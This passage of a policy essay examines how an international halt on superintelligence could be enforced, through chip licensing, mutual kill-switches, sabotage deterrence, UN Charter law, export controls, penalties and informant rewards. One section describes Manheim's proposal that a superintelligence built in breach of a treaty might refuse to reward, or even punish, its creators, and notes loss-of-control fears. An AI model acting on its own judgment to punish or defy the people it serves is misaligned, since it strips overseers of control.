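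Taiwan, the main source of AI chips, is even harder to fit into a treaty because it isn't a UN member and China claims it as its own territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's position under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty but considers itself bound by it, and it accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement would settle how inspectors get access, but not what happens if Washington and Beijing disagree about whether to send them.

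*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a rogue state whose leader doesn't understand the danger and whose neighbours belong to an alliance of world powers. All five enforcement powers could work against such a state. The page also argues that countries would have much less reason to break a treaty if most of the world understood superintelligence as global suicide. That understanding matters most in Washington and Beijing. Nobody can safely impose penalties on the United States or China, so their compliance would have to depend on it.

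### Matching a breach

A great power can threaten to resume development if its rival does. This threat requires no vote or attack, and Gan's model of a pause relies on it. It works only between near-equals. The United States would be unlikely to abandon a worldwide halt because Portugal had cheated, and would not be deterred by a Portuguese threat to resume.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) models when two blocs would keep such an agreement. If both comply, the existing balance of power continues. If one defects, it restarts the race with a better chance of winning, but the race may end in a catastrophe for both.

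In a simplified version, the existing balance is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe is worth nothing. If the first to defect wins 75% of the races that avoid catastrophe, defecting is worth

0.75 × 1.5 × (1 − *c*),

where *c* is the chance of catastrophe. Complying is better once *c* exceeds 11%. Aarne and Petrie's own calculation gives about 10% on similar assumptions.

The answer is sensitive to those assumptions. If winning is worth three times the existing balance, *c* has to exceed 56%. If winning is again worth 1.5 times the balance, but a slow response raises the defector's chance of winning from 75% to 90%, *c* has to exceed 26%. Leaders' own estimates of the risk also matter, and a government confident in its own engineers may put *c* close to zero.

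Matching therefore fails when the prize is too attractive, the breach stays secret for too long, or the victim needs months to restart.

### Chips that need several signatures

Aarne and Petrie also describe a way to bind a government that no longer wants to comply. A "guarantee processor" beside each AI chip, in a tamper-resistant enclosure, checks computing jobs against agreed rules and blocks forbidden ones. It accepts new rules only if every "approver" has signed them cryptographically. The approvers would probably be the major states or groups of states. Each set of rules expires after, say, three months, and a chip locks if its owner hasn't installed an update. A majority of approvers can extend the existing rules, so a single state can't shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign an update.

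A government could then renounce the treaty and still own chips that comply with it. Other states would not need Security Council permission or an army to enforce the rules. This counts as seizure on the scale used here, and it is one of the few forms that might work against a nuclear-armed state.

The number of signatures required on a chip's operating licence determines which states the system can restrain. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips might also need such a licence, and that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough. This guards against abuse, because all of those states would have to refuse before anyone's chips stopped. But the United States could always sign for its own chips and China for its own, so the licence would restrain only states that no major state would sign for. Requiring every signature would bind the great powers too, but each could then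 stop the others' chips, as with Aguirre's "governors".

Voting on rules raises the same problem. If a change needs ten of 15 votes, a state with five votes can be outvoted by all the others together, and would need a sixth to block the change alone. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, because a coalition might otherwise write rules that slow down the chips used mainly by one country. With vetoes, however, the rules can be only as strict as the approver most willing to take risks will accept.

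Secret circumvention is the most serious danger. China, for example, could find a flaw that frees its chips from the rules, then refuse to sign the update that would repair it. The other approvers could then either extend rules that China is evading or let them expire, which would lock their own chips while China's keep running. Aarne and Petrie concede that the possibility of such a disadvantage could be enough to make the arrangement unacceptable to key states. They think an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable, because a state without locks on its chips can respond to cheating at once.

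Factory inspections would help detect tampering. If inspectors thoroughly test one chip in every thousand, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one compromised chip when 1,000 have been tampered with. A large secret training run would need many more chips than that, so inspectors would probably catch some of them. Stealing a trained model, however, might require compromising only one device.

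A great power could also make chips without the locks. In 2025 no state had a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips, so leaving the system this way would take time and give others a chance to react. Aarne and Petrie suggest spreading the supply chain so that no bloc could produce chips alone. The United States and China have both spent heavily to become less dependent on foreign chip factories, and this proposal would require them to give up part of that goal.

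### Mutual kill-switches

A kill-switch stops a chip on command, whereas a licensed chip stops unless its permission is renewed. A kill-switch is less disruptive in ordinary times but easier to defeat, since a government may be able to block the command by disconnecting the data centre. Licences avoid that weakness, but chips keep running until their current licences expire. If each licence lasted three months, a state with a million H100s could perform another 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP after its rivals stopped signing new ones.

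Aarne and Petrie propose letting each bloc disable much of the others' AI computing power. They don't expect anyone to use this power regularly. The main purpose would be to give a lagging country enough leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology.

Each side would have to trust hardware that could cripple its economy. One solution is to put two security processors in every device, one from each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs disagree. Another is for each bloc to build the protective enclosures for the other's chips, since the builder has a strong reason to make them hard to open. Aarne and Petrie would not use this method for the processor itself, because the bloc that made it could hide a flaw and use it to restrict the other side's chips in unexpected ways.

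Even reliable switches could make a crisis worse. If each country fears that the other is about to shut down its chips, whichever acts first may gain an advantage, particularly if its rival needs those chips to respond. A shutdown would also be out of proportion to many breaches. If one Chinese laboratory ran an unlicensed experiment, Washington might hesitate to disable Chinese hospitals' AI systems in response, and Beijing would know that. A veto over particular training runs would be more proportionate, but Aarne and Petrie expect it to be harder to build.

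### Chips in third countries

Plan A proposes putting some American chips in Mongolia and some Chinese chips in Canada, where the rival could destroy them. This is a cruder kind of kill-switch, and the owner might still respond to its use as it would to an attack on its own territory.

The protection covers only the chips abroad. If the United States owned ten million H100s and moved nine million overseas, the million left at home could still perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month. Governments would probably want to keep their military computing at home, which is where a secret project would be most likely.

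The host country might be too weak to resist either side. A great power could press it to admit troops, remove inspectors or let the chips leave. If China bombed American chips in Mongolia, it would also be attacking Mongolia, so the plan would need the agreement of both Mongolia and the United States.

### AI systems as enforcers

*Treaty-Following AI* calls for new ways for states to make commitments and assure one another that they are keeping them. It cites a proposal for law-following AI agents as a possible model. An agent that followed treaties might refuse to help a government hide a data centre or plan a forbidden training run. That could slow a state that depended on agents it hadn't built. A great power can train its own agents, so its rivals would have to check that it had not made a version that ignored treaties.

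Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, would rely on superintelligence to enforce AI agreements. States and companies would publicly agree that anyone who gains by breaking an AI agreement should lose more than they gained. A superintelligence built in breach of a treaty would learn, probably from its training data, that they had agreed to this, and might refuse to reward its creators or might even punish them. Anyone considering a breach would have to take this into account.

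Neither a veto nor a nuclear arsenal would protect a great power from that penalty, but the penalty comes only after someone has built the system that a halt is meant to prevent. Manheim accepts that a superintelligence might not care about the agreement, or might serve only its creators, and argues that building such an untrustworthy system would be self-defeating. A government that expects to control its system may not be persuaded. Manheim claims only that the agreement would shift incentives at least marginally.

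### Sabotage without a treaty

Deterrence by sabotage, in which great powers wreck one another's bids for AI dominance, doesn't require other states' consent because each state acts for itself. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They argue that the means of sabotage already exist, and that governments can make the standoff safer by explaining how they would escalate and by building data centres away from cities.

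The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than the name suggests. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, whereas here a state has to attack first, to stop a project whose purpose may be unclear. Suppose a rival makes a real bid for superintelligence in 5% of years, intelligence services detect 80% of these bids, and they raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years. About 70% of alarms would be false. These figures are invented, but most alarms about a rare event will generally be false unless false alarms are even rarer.

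Sabotage may also not delay a project for long enough. A developer can restart from a saved copy of the model, disperse its chips or put them underground. If covert methods stop working, the attacker must accept defeat or bomb a nuclear-armed country. The attacker may therefore prefer to strike early, when the project is less well defended but the evidence is also weakest. Aarne and Petrie warn more generally that a state with a strong military that is falling behind in AI may feel pressure to use its military advantage while it lasts. They present mutual vetoes over chips as a less volatile version of the same standoff.

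The main argument for deterrence by sabotage is that it requires less of governments than a treaty does. It could also support a treaty by giving each great power a reason to accept inspectors who can show that its data centres are not worth attacking. It does not help small states, which would face the consequences of superintelligence but have little ability to sabotage an American or Chinese project.

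### When international law permits force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. The exceptions are Security Council authorisation and self-defence under Article 51. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* argues that neither exception covered the American campaign against Iran.

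Lawyers are beginning to consider how these rules apply to AI. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) respond to technology leaders' warnings by calling for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, a post on the blog Future of Citizenship, discusses the use of force to stop rogue AI.

The clearest legal basis for bombing a data centre would be Article 42 of the UN Charter, which lets the Security Council authorise military action to maintain or restore peace. The Council can act on a threat without waiting for an attack, and it could decide that a training run was such a threat. A resolution needs votes from nine of the 15 members and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. A permanent member can veto military action against itself, because the rule that parties to a dispute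 must abstain applies only to votes on peaceful settlement.

Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs", and some lawyers read this literally, so that a state may use force only after an attack has begun. Others say a state may act first against an imminent attack, under a test that dates from a British raid on the American steamer *Caroline* in 1837. The need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A UN panel accepted action against imminent attacks in 2004, but said that states should take more distant threats to the Security Council. In 2002, the United States had claimed a broader right to act even when the time and place of an enemy's attack were uncertain.

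Scher and colleagues need something close to that broader right. Their supporters could argue that a training run creates an imminent danger when the last chance to stop it is about to pass. But self-defence is a response to an attack, and Scher and colleagues mainly fear that a government will lose control of its own system. Such an accident, even one that killed everyone, is hard to classify as an attack. International law also has a plea of necessity for grave and imminent dangers, but that plea cannot excuse breaking the most basic rules, including the prohibition of aggression.

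Advance consent might provide another legal basis. A government may invite foreign forces onto its territory, and some treaties appear to give that permission in advance. The African Union's members gave it the right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee let Britain, Greece and Turkey each take "action" to restore Cyprus's constitutional order. Turkey relied on the treaty when it invaded in 1974, and lawyers still disagree about whether "action" included force.

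Like the Cyprus treaty, Article XII of the proposed halt treaty lets one state act on its own judgement. The members' promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression is the closest the article comes to consent. A government that can withdraw its consent will probably do so when an attack is near. If it cannot, the clause starts to look like permission for aggression, which no treaty can give. The UN Charter also takes priority over any conflicting treaty, and consent would be a doubtful basis for attacking a state that had left the treaty.

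A great power can often ignore a legal judgment against it. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had used force unlawfully against Nicaragua. The United States then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance.

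## Pressure on states that do not sign

An AI treaty does not bind states that never join it. If the members ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, a company can move its engineers and money to a non-member country and train there lawfully. The host gains investment, tax revenue and perhaps a share of the model, while everyone is exposed to the danger.

A single country that hosts superintelligence projects could defeat a treaty meant to prevent them, whereas tax havens deprive other governments of only some of their revenue. Suppose each of 190 countries has a 99% chance of turning such projects away for a decade. The chance that all of them do is 15%. If a lack of chips and electricity leaves only 30 countries able to host a large training run, the chance rises to 74%. These odds are invented, but they show why most designs include measures to reduce the number of possible hosts as well as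 to persuade governments to join.

Members might not have long to react. Finke cites 12 months as the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre. A gigawatt could power about a million H100s, enough for a 10²⁷ FLOP run in a month.

### What the law allows

The members have no legal authority over a host state that has not signed. Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (United Nations, 1980), a treaty creates no duties or rights for an outside state without its consent. Article 35 requires consent to a duty to be express and in writing, while Article 36 lets the parties presume consent to a right until the outside state objects. If the parties meant that right to be permanent, Article 37 bars them from withdrawing it without the outside state's agreement. Article 38 allows for a treaty rule to bind outside states as customary law, but this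 usually takes widespread practice by states that believe the law requires it.

Article I of the halt treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues allows only members to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Non-signatories are not bound by that article, but members can promise one another not to sell them chips. Most lawful pressure on outsiders therefore consists of duties that members accept for themselves. The draft also makes each member responsible for its own part in a cross-border project, as when a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. If members enforced this rule, a non-signatory that hosted such a project would have to do without members' companies and residents.

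### From offers to coercion

The mildest form of pressure is to offer benefits for joining. Scher and colleagues count security, access to AI infrastructure, and the right to own and make chips without a hostile response among the reasons to join. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a broader bargain led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and together keep high-risk systems from outsiders. The benefits might include subsidised models, computing capacity to run them, or cash, and O'Keefe wants the recipients to take the lead in deciding what would be attractive. A state could accept chips and model parameters, then leave the agreement and keep them. Renting it computing power avoids much of this risk because the owner can end the service.

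American policy analysts already treat access to chips and AI as a bargaining tool. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment recommended sorting countries into tiers for chip exports and using chips to make deals with "geopolitical swing states". CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, supported secure data centres in the Gulf, with safeguards to stop the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in computing capacity. It also wanted to give other countries useful AI applications so they would need less frontier computing of their own. These offers are meant to preserve an American lead, but a treaty could use similar offers to discourage havens.

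If offers don't persuade a state to sign, members can refuse to supply it. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members would normally deny outsiders both AI chips and the equipment to make them. Members would also need the technical body's permission to sell outsiders any other chip made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, which includes the processors in modern phones and laptops. If the body often refused permission, it could damage an outsider's whole economy.

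The draft lets states that do not sign keep using cloud computing. Koopmanschap and Barten list restrictions on it among the draft's policies, but Scher and colleagues mention a ban only as a further step, which could extend to using AI models over the internet. There is a good reason to delay a ban: a state that rents monitored chips has less need to build its own data centre, and members can see what it does with them.

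Members can also restrict trade with non-members. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions rather than individual companies. Auditors would check whether a country had adopted minimum standards and could enforce them. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips to them.

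Aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines but does not close any state's airspace. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. Trager and colleagues report that the number of airline accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers. Better aircraft probably account for much of that improvement.

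An import ban on AI is harder to apply, because a customs officer can identify a foreign airliner but cannot tell which model helped design a car or write its software. Trager and colleagues suggest that existing ways of tracing digital files could help. The larger weakness is that a government seeking superintelligence for its army may not care whether it can export the results. Trager and colleagues deliberately leave military AI to other agreements.

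Trade measures must also comply with World Trade Organization rules. Trager and colleagues think they could, under exceptions for protecting life and essential security interests. Some of those exceptions apply only if the measure is necessary, which depends on how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Tying a ban to an agreed international standard would help show that it is not disguised protection for domestic companies.

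Scher and colleagues also list asset restrictions and visa bans. Freezing foreign bank accounts could hurt a small host that buys its equipment abroad, and visa bans could discourage the few hundred specialists a frontier project needs. The final step is force, which has an especially weak legal basis against a state that never consented.

### Certification and who enforces it

A country that punishes a haven usually loses some trade, so each government would prefer that others do it. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement of the trade ban a condition of certification. Suppose a member's AI trade is worth $5 billion a year with a haven and $100 billion with other members. If it keeps trading with the haven, it loses its certificate and risks the $100 billion, so enforcing the ban is cheaper.

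The same rule could destroy the system if a large market left. A country that did $60 billion of its AI trade with the United States and $40 billion with everyone else would have a reason to follow the United States out. Trager and colleagues accept that other countries could follow in a cascade if a few key markets left, and that this stronger version would be harder to launch.

Certification also needs a common standard. Trager and colleagues offer an example in which countries license models above 10²⁴ FLOP and data centres with more than 1,000 chips. Current laws are far from such a standard. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that 17 of the 20 define the models their rules cover, but only the European Union and South Korea use a numerical threshold. The jurisdictions do address similar subjects, which would give negotiators a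 starting point.

Auditors might also reward good paperwork. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, reported that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. Trager and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell whether money laundering fell as a result.

| Power | Trager and colleagues | O'Keefe |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Members: stated, audits of national regulators, and of companies on request. Outsiders: implied, tracing AI in imports | Members: stated, inspections, peer reviews and checks on large cloud customers. Outsiders: implied, intelligence |
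| Licensing | Members: stated, national licences. Outsiders: none | Members: none before training, but rules on releasing dangerous models. Outsiders: none |
| Sanctions | Members: stated, loss of certification. Outsiders: stated, import bans and optional export controls | Members: stated, expulsion and loss of supplies. Outsiders: stated, refusal of chips and cloud computing |
| Seizure | Members: implied, each government against its own companies. Outsiders: none | Members: implied, the same. Outsiders: stated as a possibility, limits built into exported chips |
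| Force | None | Implied only if members must stop a determined outsider |

Both designs require seizure powers to control companies and sanctions to pressure governments. O'Keefe wants to reduce the chance that outsiders obtain high-risk systems, but guaranteeing that they never do would require force.

### The smallest coalition that could cut off supply

A frontier AI chip needs advanced logic (the main processor), high-bandwidth memory, and packaging that joins the two. Factories also need ASML's lithography machines. Losing any one of these inputs eventually stops production, so a coalition does not have to control them all.

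| Input | Suppliers | Governments that could withhold it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | The Netherlands | Prevents expansion, but existing factories keep running |
| Advanced logic | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel far behind | Taiwan, South Korea and the United States | Stops new chips once stocks run out |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC at the necessary scale | Taiwan | The same |
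| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | South Korea and the United States | The same |

Taiwan alone could in theory stop most production by withholding packaging, but it depends on American weapons and Dutch machines and would be unlikely to act without Washington. The United States has wide influence because its export rules can cover foreign goods made with American technology. A coalition of the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would control every item in the table. If Taiwan hesitated, South Korea and the United States could still withhold memory. Japan, Germany and Britain supply other important equipment, materials and designs, so their support would make the embargo harder to evade.

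Four governments could therefore stop most new frontier chips, but they could not keep existing chips out of a particular country. Anyone who owns chips can resell them, so every member with a large stock has to police its own dealers and data centres. If 0.5% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips reached that country, and each matched an H100, it could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about ten months.

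The coalition also has to include China or prevent it from supplying others. O'Keefe warned in 2024 that Chips for Peace would be "seriously weakened" if China built an independent chip industry and stayed outside. Scher and colleagues avoid that problem in their proposal by making China a founder. The smallest coalition likely to last is therefore the four suppliers and China, which would be much harder to assemble than the four alone.

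### What has leaked through export controls

American controls on chip sales to China are the best available test of supply denial. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, or about 5,300 chips at $30,000 each. Those chips could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a week but would need 15 years to reach 10²⁷, so a network of this size threatens a training ban with a low compute threshold much more than one with a high threshold. If twenty such networks pooled their chips, they could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about nine months.

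Smugglers can buy chips in countries that face few controls. The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2025 that largely removing controls on countries other than China would allow large-scale smuggling to continue. A small state that did not sign would probably obtain fewer chips than China has, since it has less money and fewer companies to place orders. If China signed, its customs officers would also have a reason to help stop the smuggling.

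China's own chip production is a longer-lasting gap in an embargo. A senior US export-control official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If each had four-fifths of the performance of an H100, those chips could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about six months. So even an embargo with no smuggling would have delayed a Chinese project at that cap but not prevented it. This evidence counts heavily against an embargo on China but much less against one on a small haven, because most countries have no comparable industry.

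Export controls on chips do little to stop the spread of finished models. OpenAI released the parameters of gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, five times the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues. The model can run on a single 80-gigabyte chip. Developers can also train their own models on the answers of a rival's model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

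Offering outsiders access to members' models is the mildest form of pressure, but it also helps outsiders catch up, because they can learn from those models. This matters less under a full halt, because the members' models would stop improving and a copy is unlikely to be much better than the original. Under Chips for Peace, the members' models would keep improving, and outsiders could keep learning from them.

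### States with no say

Under the halt, a country can own large numbers of AI chips only if it accepts limits that the United States and China set and can change without its vote. If it refuses, it loses access to a technology that may become essential to its economy. Most countries in this position did little to create the danger. Past bargains also give them reason to doubt promises of compensation. O'Keefe acknowledges that some in the Global South think the benefit-sharing programmes of bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency have fallen short.

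Supporters can reply that a haven also imposes a risk on people who had no say, including those in other poor countries. They can add that the halt is more equal than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five states keep their bombs, because the United States and China would have to stop too. American and Chinese companies would give up the most, and only executive council members would pay for the treaty's regular budget. But the two countries would keep most of the world's chips, so they would still have an advantage over other states under equal limits.

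O'Keefe cannot give that reply, because the leading members of Chips for Peace would keep developing frontier AI while denying it to outsiders. The case for Chips for Peace depends on whether the promised benefits are large and reliable. Members could make the benefits more reliable by using Articles 36 and 37 of the Vienna Convention to give outside states a permanent legal right to some of them, but this would also give those states less reason to join.

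Trager and colleagues propose giving seats on the certifying organisation's board to states both with and without frontier AI. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose board reserves places for the states most advanced in nuclear technology at the time. The new organisation could also monitor companies for governments that cannot afford their own regulator. Trager and colleagues warn that a board too divided to act would fail, and that some states might use their seats to look for technical secrets.

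Giving more states a vote would slow decisions, but it might improve enforcement. Cutting off supplies to a haven depends on customs officers and company registries in many countries that will never build a frontier model. A government that thinks the terms are unjust has little reason to search a shipment bound for a haven.

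## Criminal law, personal liability and whistleblowers

Besides searching shipments, countries would have to apply the treaty to companies and their staff. Their police and courts can do this only once the government has written its treaty obligations into national law.

### The duty to legislate

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything the convention forbids the state itself to do. Each member must back the ban with penal law, apply that law to its citizens abroad, and help other members with their investigations. The penalties may be criminal or administrative, according to a legal paper from the OPCW, the organisation that runs the convention. The OPCW does not prosecute anyone itself and describes its role as assisting the states that do (OPCW, 2026).

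Members report each year on how far they have met the duty. The figures below come from the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025).

| Members' laws | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cover all the basic measures | 107 | 130 |
| Cover some of them | 35 | 36 |
| None adopted or reported | 47 | 27 |

The convention took effect in 1997, and 28 years later a third of its 193 members still had no complete law. The true share may be higher, because the figures rely on governments' own reports. Only nine of the 27 members in the last row answered the 2025 survey.

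Many of the missing laws probably do little harm, since a country with no chemical industry has few people to prosecute, but an AI company looking for a place to train could seek out such a gap. The rule on citizens abroad would then matter a great deal, because an American engineer who moved to a country with no AI law to do banned training would still be committing a crime under American law. In 2025, 132 members of the convention reported a full rule of this kind.

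Members have done worse at updating their laws than at passing them. In June 2020 a change to the convention's list of the most dangerous chemicals took effect for every member. Five years later 82 members had put it into national law and 12 were working on it. The other 99 had not done so or had not told the OPCW. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a training limit would have to fall by a factor of 243 over five years to remain equally strict, so a country that copied the original number into its criminal code would soon be enforcing a useless limit. Some members of the chemical convention avoid this problem by having their laws refer directly to the treaty's list. An AI law could likewise refer to the treaty's current limit, although some constitutions may not let a foreign committee change what counts as a crime.

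### What the halt treaty asks of national law

Article IX of the halt treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues requires each member to have an agency that explains the research ban to scientists whose work comes close to what it forbids, and punishes those who break it. Penalties must be proportionate and strong enough to deter. The draft sets no minimum penalty, so one member could imprison offenders while another fined them. The agency must also give scientists a secure way to report forbidden discoveries they make by accident, which they might otherwise hide.

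Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which punished unauthorised disclosures with fines and prison, as a precedent. Their proposed ban also covers funding, teaching and publishing forbidden research, so it could apply to lecturers as well as laboratories. In the United States, that would raise the question of whether such secrecy violates free speech, which the courts have never settled. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

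Scher and colleagues would also use incentives. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs so that they had less reason to sell their skills. A halt would put many AI researchers out of work, and a similar programme for them would probably cost far less than finding those who later joined secret laboratories.

The draft allows American and Chinese officials to interview researchers, and the researcher's own government may supervise to prevent misconduct. Supervision protects the researcher from threats or recruitment by a foreign service, but few people will reveal a state secret in front of their own government. Inspectors in Iraq had this problem in early 2003, when scientists they wanted to question in private insisted on having an Iraqi official present.

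Article X protects people who report violations in good faith, including contractors, suppliers and public officials, along with relatives who are at risk. Members must prevent dismissal, prosecution and other retaliation against them. Secrecy and non-disparagement agreements cannot be enforced against a protected report. Members must also offer informants and their families asylum and safe passage. The United States has done this before on a small scale. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law provided up to 750 visas for former Soviet weapons scientists.

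The protection covers reports to any member government as well as to the treaty body. A Chinese engineer could therefore tell the CIA about a hidden data centre, and China would be obliged not to punish the engineer. Few governments have ever accepted a similar obligation.

### American law in 2026

Existing American laws on frontier AI are much milder, and those in California, New York and Illinois don't make it a crime to train a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That is 0.2% of $500 million, the annual revenue at which the law starts to apply. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same month and adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

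They also leave gaps for employees who want to report risks. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that SB 53 protects safety warnings only about risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law gave him little help.

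The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect anyone who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back and double the lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Senators from both parties introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025), and Legisletter showed it still in committee in June 2026. That month, two of those senators, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still lobbying both armed services committees over the defence bill on 6 October (*Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026).

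The state laws may not last in their present form. A House proposal would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but saw no quick path to a law.

Whistleblower protections for private-sector workers in the United States mostly cover reports of lawbreaking, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal. A treaty that made training runs above a fixed size a crime would simplify an engineer's position, because those protections would be more likely to cover a report of one.

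### Firms, executives or engineers

Fines on companies work best against carelessness, such as poor records or a training run that exceeded the limit because nobody was keeping track. They are weak against a company that is deliberately trying to build superintelligence, because a fine cannot take more than the company has. Suppose a company worth $50 billion thinks a secret run has a one-in-ten chance of winning a prize worth $1 trillion. The gamble is worth $100 billion to its owners, so even the certain loss of the company would not deter them.

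Prison is a different kind of threat because an executive cannot pass it on to shareholders or an insurer. But it is hard to prove what the executive knew. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron fraud, addresses this by requiring the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify their accounts each quarter, with criminal penalties for false statements. Scher suggests a wider version for AI, in which five or more employees from different divisions regularly state that no forbidden research is under way or planned. He accepts that this would not stop a highly competent cheat. It would still give several people a personal reason to check how the computers are being used.

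Engineers are the hardest people for a secret project to replace, because so few have the skills. Scher also considers sting operations, in which police pose as recruiters for an illegal project, so that a real recruiter would have trouble gaining anyone's trust. But harsh penalties would frighten people doing legal research close to the line, and an engineer who has already worked on a forbidden training run may keep quiet to avoid prison. Competition authorities face the same problem with price-fixing cartels, and many grant immunity to the first member that confesses. Article X forbids prosecution as retaliation, but leaves open whether an informant who took part in the violation could face charges for it.

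The best combination is probably prison for executives who order or knowingly allow a forbidden training run and fines for firms whose controls fail. Engineers should face charges only if they knew the run was illegal, and the first to report it should not be prosecuted.

### Paying informants

Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking many kinds of claim, partly because small individual chances of reporting add up across a large staff. If a secret project employs 200 people and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that nobody does is 13%. If a reward raises each person's chance to 2%, that figure falls below 2%. Real employees' decisions are not independent, and a careful employer would hire loyal people, but a small change in individual willingness to report can still greatly change the chance of exposure.

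The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects with their help. Scher calls the scheme a direct model for AI. It has paid more than $2 billion since 2010, including almost $600 million to 68 people in 2023, when the SEC received over 18,000 tips. Awards come years after the tips, so the two 2023 figures are not directly comparable, but clearly only a tiny share of tips leads to a reward. An AI treaty body would need enough staff to sort through the rest. A similar scheme at the US tax authority has paid over $1 billion since 2007 on more than $6 billion collected. These sums show that informants provide valuable information, but not how many would have done so without payment.

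Bradley Birkenfeld, the most famous tax informant, was an American who worked for the Swiss bank UBS. He told the US authorities how the bank helped clients hide money, and went to prison for his own part in the scheme. In 2012 he received a $104 million reward for his information. An engineer deciding whether to report a secret training run would consider both the reward and the prison sentence.

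A treaty fund could not work quite like the SEC's, because a hidden government project would pay no fines that could be shared with informants. Members would have to put money in beforehand and tie the rewards to something inspectors can count. If the reward were 10% of the value of the chips found, a tip that exposed 10,000 H100s at $30,000 each would earn $30 million, and $1 billion would cover 33 such tips. A reward that grows with the number of chips gives informants a reason to wait while the site expands, so the fund should add a bonus for reports made before training starts.

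A reward program for informants should also pay only after someone has confirmed the report. The Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who gained asylum in Germany, invented the mobile germ-weapons laboratories that the United States cited in its case for war in 2003. Under the halt treaty, a false report could lead to an airstrike. But confirmation usually requires an inspection that both the United States and China must approve, so the United States could keep an informant who correctly reported a site in Nevada from ever being paid by refusing the inspection.

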